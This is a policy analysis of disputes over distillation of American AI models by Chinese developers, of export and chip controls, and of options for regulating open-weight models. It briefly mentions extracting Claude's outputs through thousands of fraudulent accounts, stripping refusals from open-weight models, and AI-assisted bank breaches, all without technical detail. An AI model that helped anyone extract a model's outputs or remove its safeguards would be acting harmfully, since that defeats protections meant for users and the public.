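Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about developers who distil a rival's model by collecting its outputs without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in February 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

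The US government made the same accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, wrote in a memorandum that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of American models, according to a news agency report carried by PBS (2026). The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require assessments of such campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

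In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Uren (2026) concluded in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration had settled its internal debate in favour of the view that Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property.

Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account, is good evidence, if correct, that somebody extracted Claude's answers on a large scale. However, the count comes from Anthropic's own records, and the government has published little of the information behind its accusations. The count also doesn't measure how much the answers improved anyone's model. Developers use distilled answers later in training, when a fairly small set of good examples can change a model a great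 deal. The answers could therefore matter even if they contained far less text than the trillions of tokens large models first learn from. At 2,000 tokens per exchange (an invented figure), they would total 32 billion tokens.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he did not think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. His doubt is more credible because OpenAI is one of the accusers. Uren reports that Lambert also considers the effect of distillation overstated and thinks it is becoming less important as training methods change.

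The hacking tests give them some support. Lebovic found that GLM-5.1 was better at exploiting unpublished flaws than Opus 4.6, the model Z.ai allegedly copied. Copying alone is unlikely to make a model better than the original at solving new problems. But it could still have given Z.ai a low-cost start, and the company's own training could have supplied the rest.

The best evidence that distillation matters came in late November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic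 had added new safeguards in October, including limits on editing a conversation's history.

That comes from one anonymous source, and Z.ai did release another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. Z.ai says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times its size. If copying were the main source of Chinese progress, the capability lag should grow noticeably over the next few releases. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the safeguards from that of new chip limits, which arrived at almost the same time.

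Kratsios also objected to distillation on safety grounds, writing that it lets foreign developers strip out security protocols, ASIS International reports. But people can remove the refusals from any open-weight model, distilled or not. Ending distillation could therefore delay releases, but it would not make the released models harder to misuse.

### Slowing the next model

A rule on computing power could also delay future releases. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a November rule that restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. The rule aims to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they cannot import. Losing that access could hurt them, since DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5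 per cent of America's computing power.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times. Suppose each release is four months behind the closed frontier on the day it comes out, and then ages until the next one:

average lag = lag at release + half the interval between releases

By slowing releases from every six months to every 12, the rule would raise the average lag from seven months to ten. Defenders would gain about three months, or more if slower training also left each model further behind at release. They would gain less if another developer released a comparable model in between, as Z.ai or DeepSeek probably would unless the rule slowed them equally.

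### Restricting what Americans use

In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party combined the argument about copying with one about dependence. It compares Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The report also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

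*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the committees’ 12 recommendations. The committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, record which models go into software products, test Chinese models systematically and fund American open-weight alternatives.

Those restrictions could help if Chinese models write unsafe code for particular customers, or if a supplier later changes its terms. They would do little about attackers. For example, an American procurement rule would not have prevented the series of breaches at large South Korean banks in late September and early October that the committees warn about. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

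The committees warn that people can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars. The same would be true of an equally capable American open-weight model, so the warning is in some tension with their call for American alternatives.

The administration has also considered milder measures. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports a plan to make companies that use Chinese AI say so on their websites. One such company is Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen, though Airbnb says it runs "overwhelmingly" on American models. The plan would embarrass some companies, but it would not stop ransomware gangs from using Chinese models.

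Another option is the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI. Washington Has a Different Plan* (2026) reports that officials had considered adding several Chinese laboratories, and says this would effectively block American access to their technology. But Z.ai is already on the list, according to the House committees, and Hugging Face could still use the company's GLM-5.2 model to investigate a break-in to its own systems. This suggests that listing a laboratory would not block access to its open weights. The list mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, and they can download a free file without sending the company anything.

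### Laboratories, lobbyists and think tanks

People can accuse Chinese companies of distillation without wanting a ban on open-weight models, and the report that leading laboratories are lobbying for a ban relies on a single anonymous source. Ball doubts the usual claims about copying but still calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because, he says, they discourage investment in better models. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. It wants a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely.

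Companies also lobby for open weights. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions, after proposals that included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on, so their commercial interest in open weights is as clear as OpenAI's and Anthropic's interest in restricting them.

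Think tanks often treat Chinese open-weight models as commercial competition. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Williams (2026) warns that America's focus on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. That is a reason to build competing models, but it is not by itself evidence of how dangerous either country's models are.

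AISI is more concerned with misuse, but it did not propose a ban in its July study. It wrote that no current approach guarantees safety and recommended combining several, including changes to training, better safeguards, audits and controls on access.

### China's October draft

The Chinese government can order Z.ai or Moonshot to keep its next model's weights private, which the American government cannot do. In a July speech in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source, but also called for early warning and emergency response systems because AI was advancing so fast (CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026)). Around that time, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

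On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's control catalogue. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on the country's key sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Other entries would need an export licence.

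AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offer simplified licensing for open-source exports. GLM-5.3 would therefore stay available. A future release that contained restricted technology could need a licence first, which would let officials block it. It is hard to guess how often they would do so, because the simplified procedure could become a formality. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register some transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

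The draft does not restrict foreigners' access to models that developers host themselves. This could encourage Chinese companies to sell access instead of publishing weights. They could then monitor users and ban criminals, although DeepSeek's record suggests that some would make little effort to do so.

China Money Network's *China's Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) reports that the proposed export restrictions could cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain leading capabilities. That size threshold would cover Kimi K3 and the delayed GLM-5.5, but not the much smaller GLM-5.3, which worried security researchers more than either. The effect on hacking would therefore depend on how officials defined "leading capabilities".

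Some Chinese scholars want to go further. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Huang Li to forbid publishing the weights of any model that people could use to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Applied strictly, that rule would have prevented the open release of GLM-5.3 and probably of most good coding models.

### What a rule can still change

| Proposal | Effect on weights already copied abroad | What it could change |
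|---|---|---|
| US ban on using or hosting certain models | None | American hosting and commercial use |
| Sanctions or Entity List | None | Developers' access to American technology and money |
| Licence or test before release | None | Future releases by developers within the government's reach |
| Staged release | None | How long defenders have before the next release |
| Agreement with China | None | Future Chinese releases |
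| Hardening software | Makes them less useful for attacks | The harm from later models too, open or closed |

A ban on hosting would most hinder attackers who rent access to a model because they can't afford the hardware. It would work best against very large models such as Kimi K3 and worst against small ones that run on a single machine. Attackers could still rent from a host in another country.

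Licensing and required tests would mainly bind American developers. An article in Tech Policy Press calls bans a terrible idea but argues that open-weight models should meet the same risk-reduction requirements as closed ones. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether American law treats weights as speech, and wants any licensing system to include protections for speech in case it does. Restrictions could also drive users towards Chinese models. Just Security makes that argument against shutting down American open-weight development, and it applies to some extent to slow or expensive tests too. The government could avoid part of the problem by requiring the same tests of any model that companies host or sell in the United States, whoever made it.

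Staged release needs the developer's cooperation or an order from its own government, so the United States would have to persuade Chinese developers or Beijing to adopt it. Talks could start from a shared interest in preventing misuse, which Beijing's draft lists among its aims. A criminal can use GLM-5.3 to attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one. A modest agreement might give defenders in both countries access to a model for a minimum period, longer than Z.ai's two weeks, before anyone published its weights. But each government would have to trust the other's developers to report what their models can do, and the sanctions that Bessent threatened would make that harder.

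Hardening software does not require agreement about why Chinese developers act as they do. Repairing a flaw stops attackers from exploiting it, whether they are someone who downloaded GLM-5.3 in August, a spy agency with a private model or a criminal who has tricked a closed model into helping. For the months before open-weight models catch up, AISI similarly repeats the recommendation of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations invest in basic security and use AI in their defences. Both are hard for hospitals and small firms with few staff.
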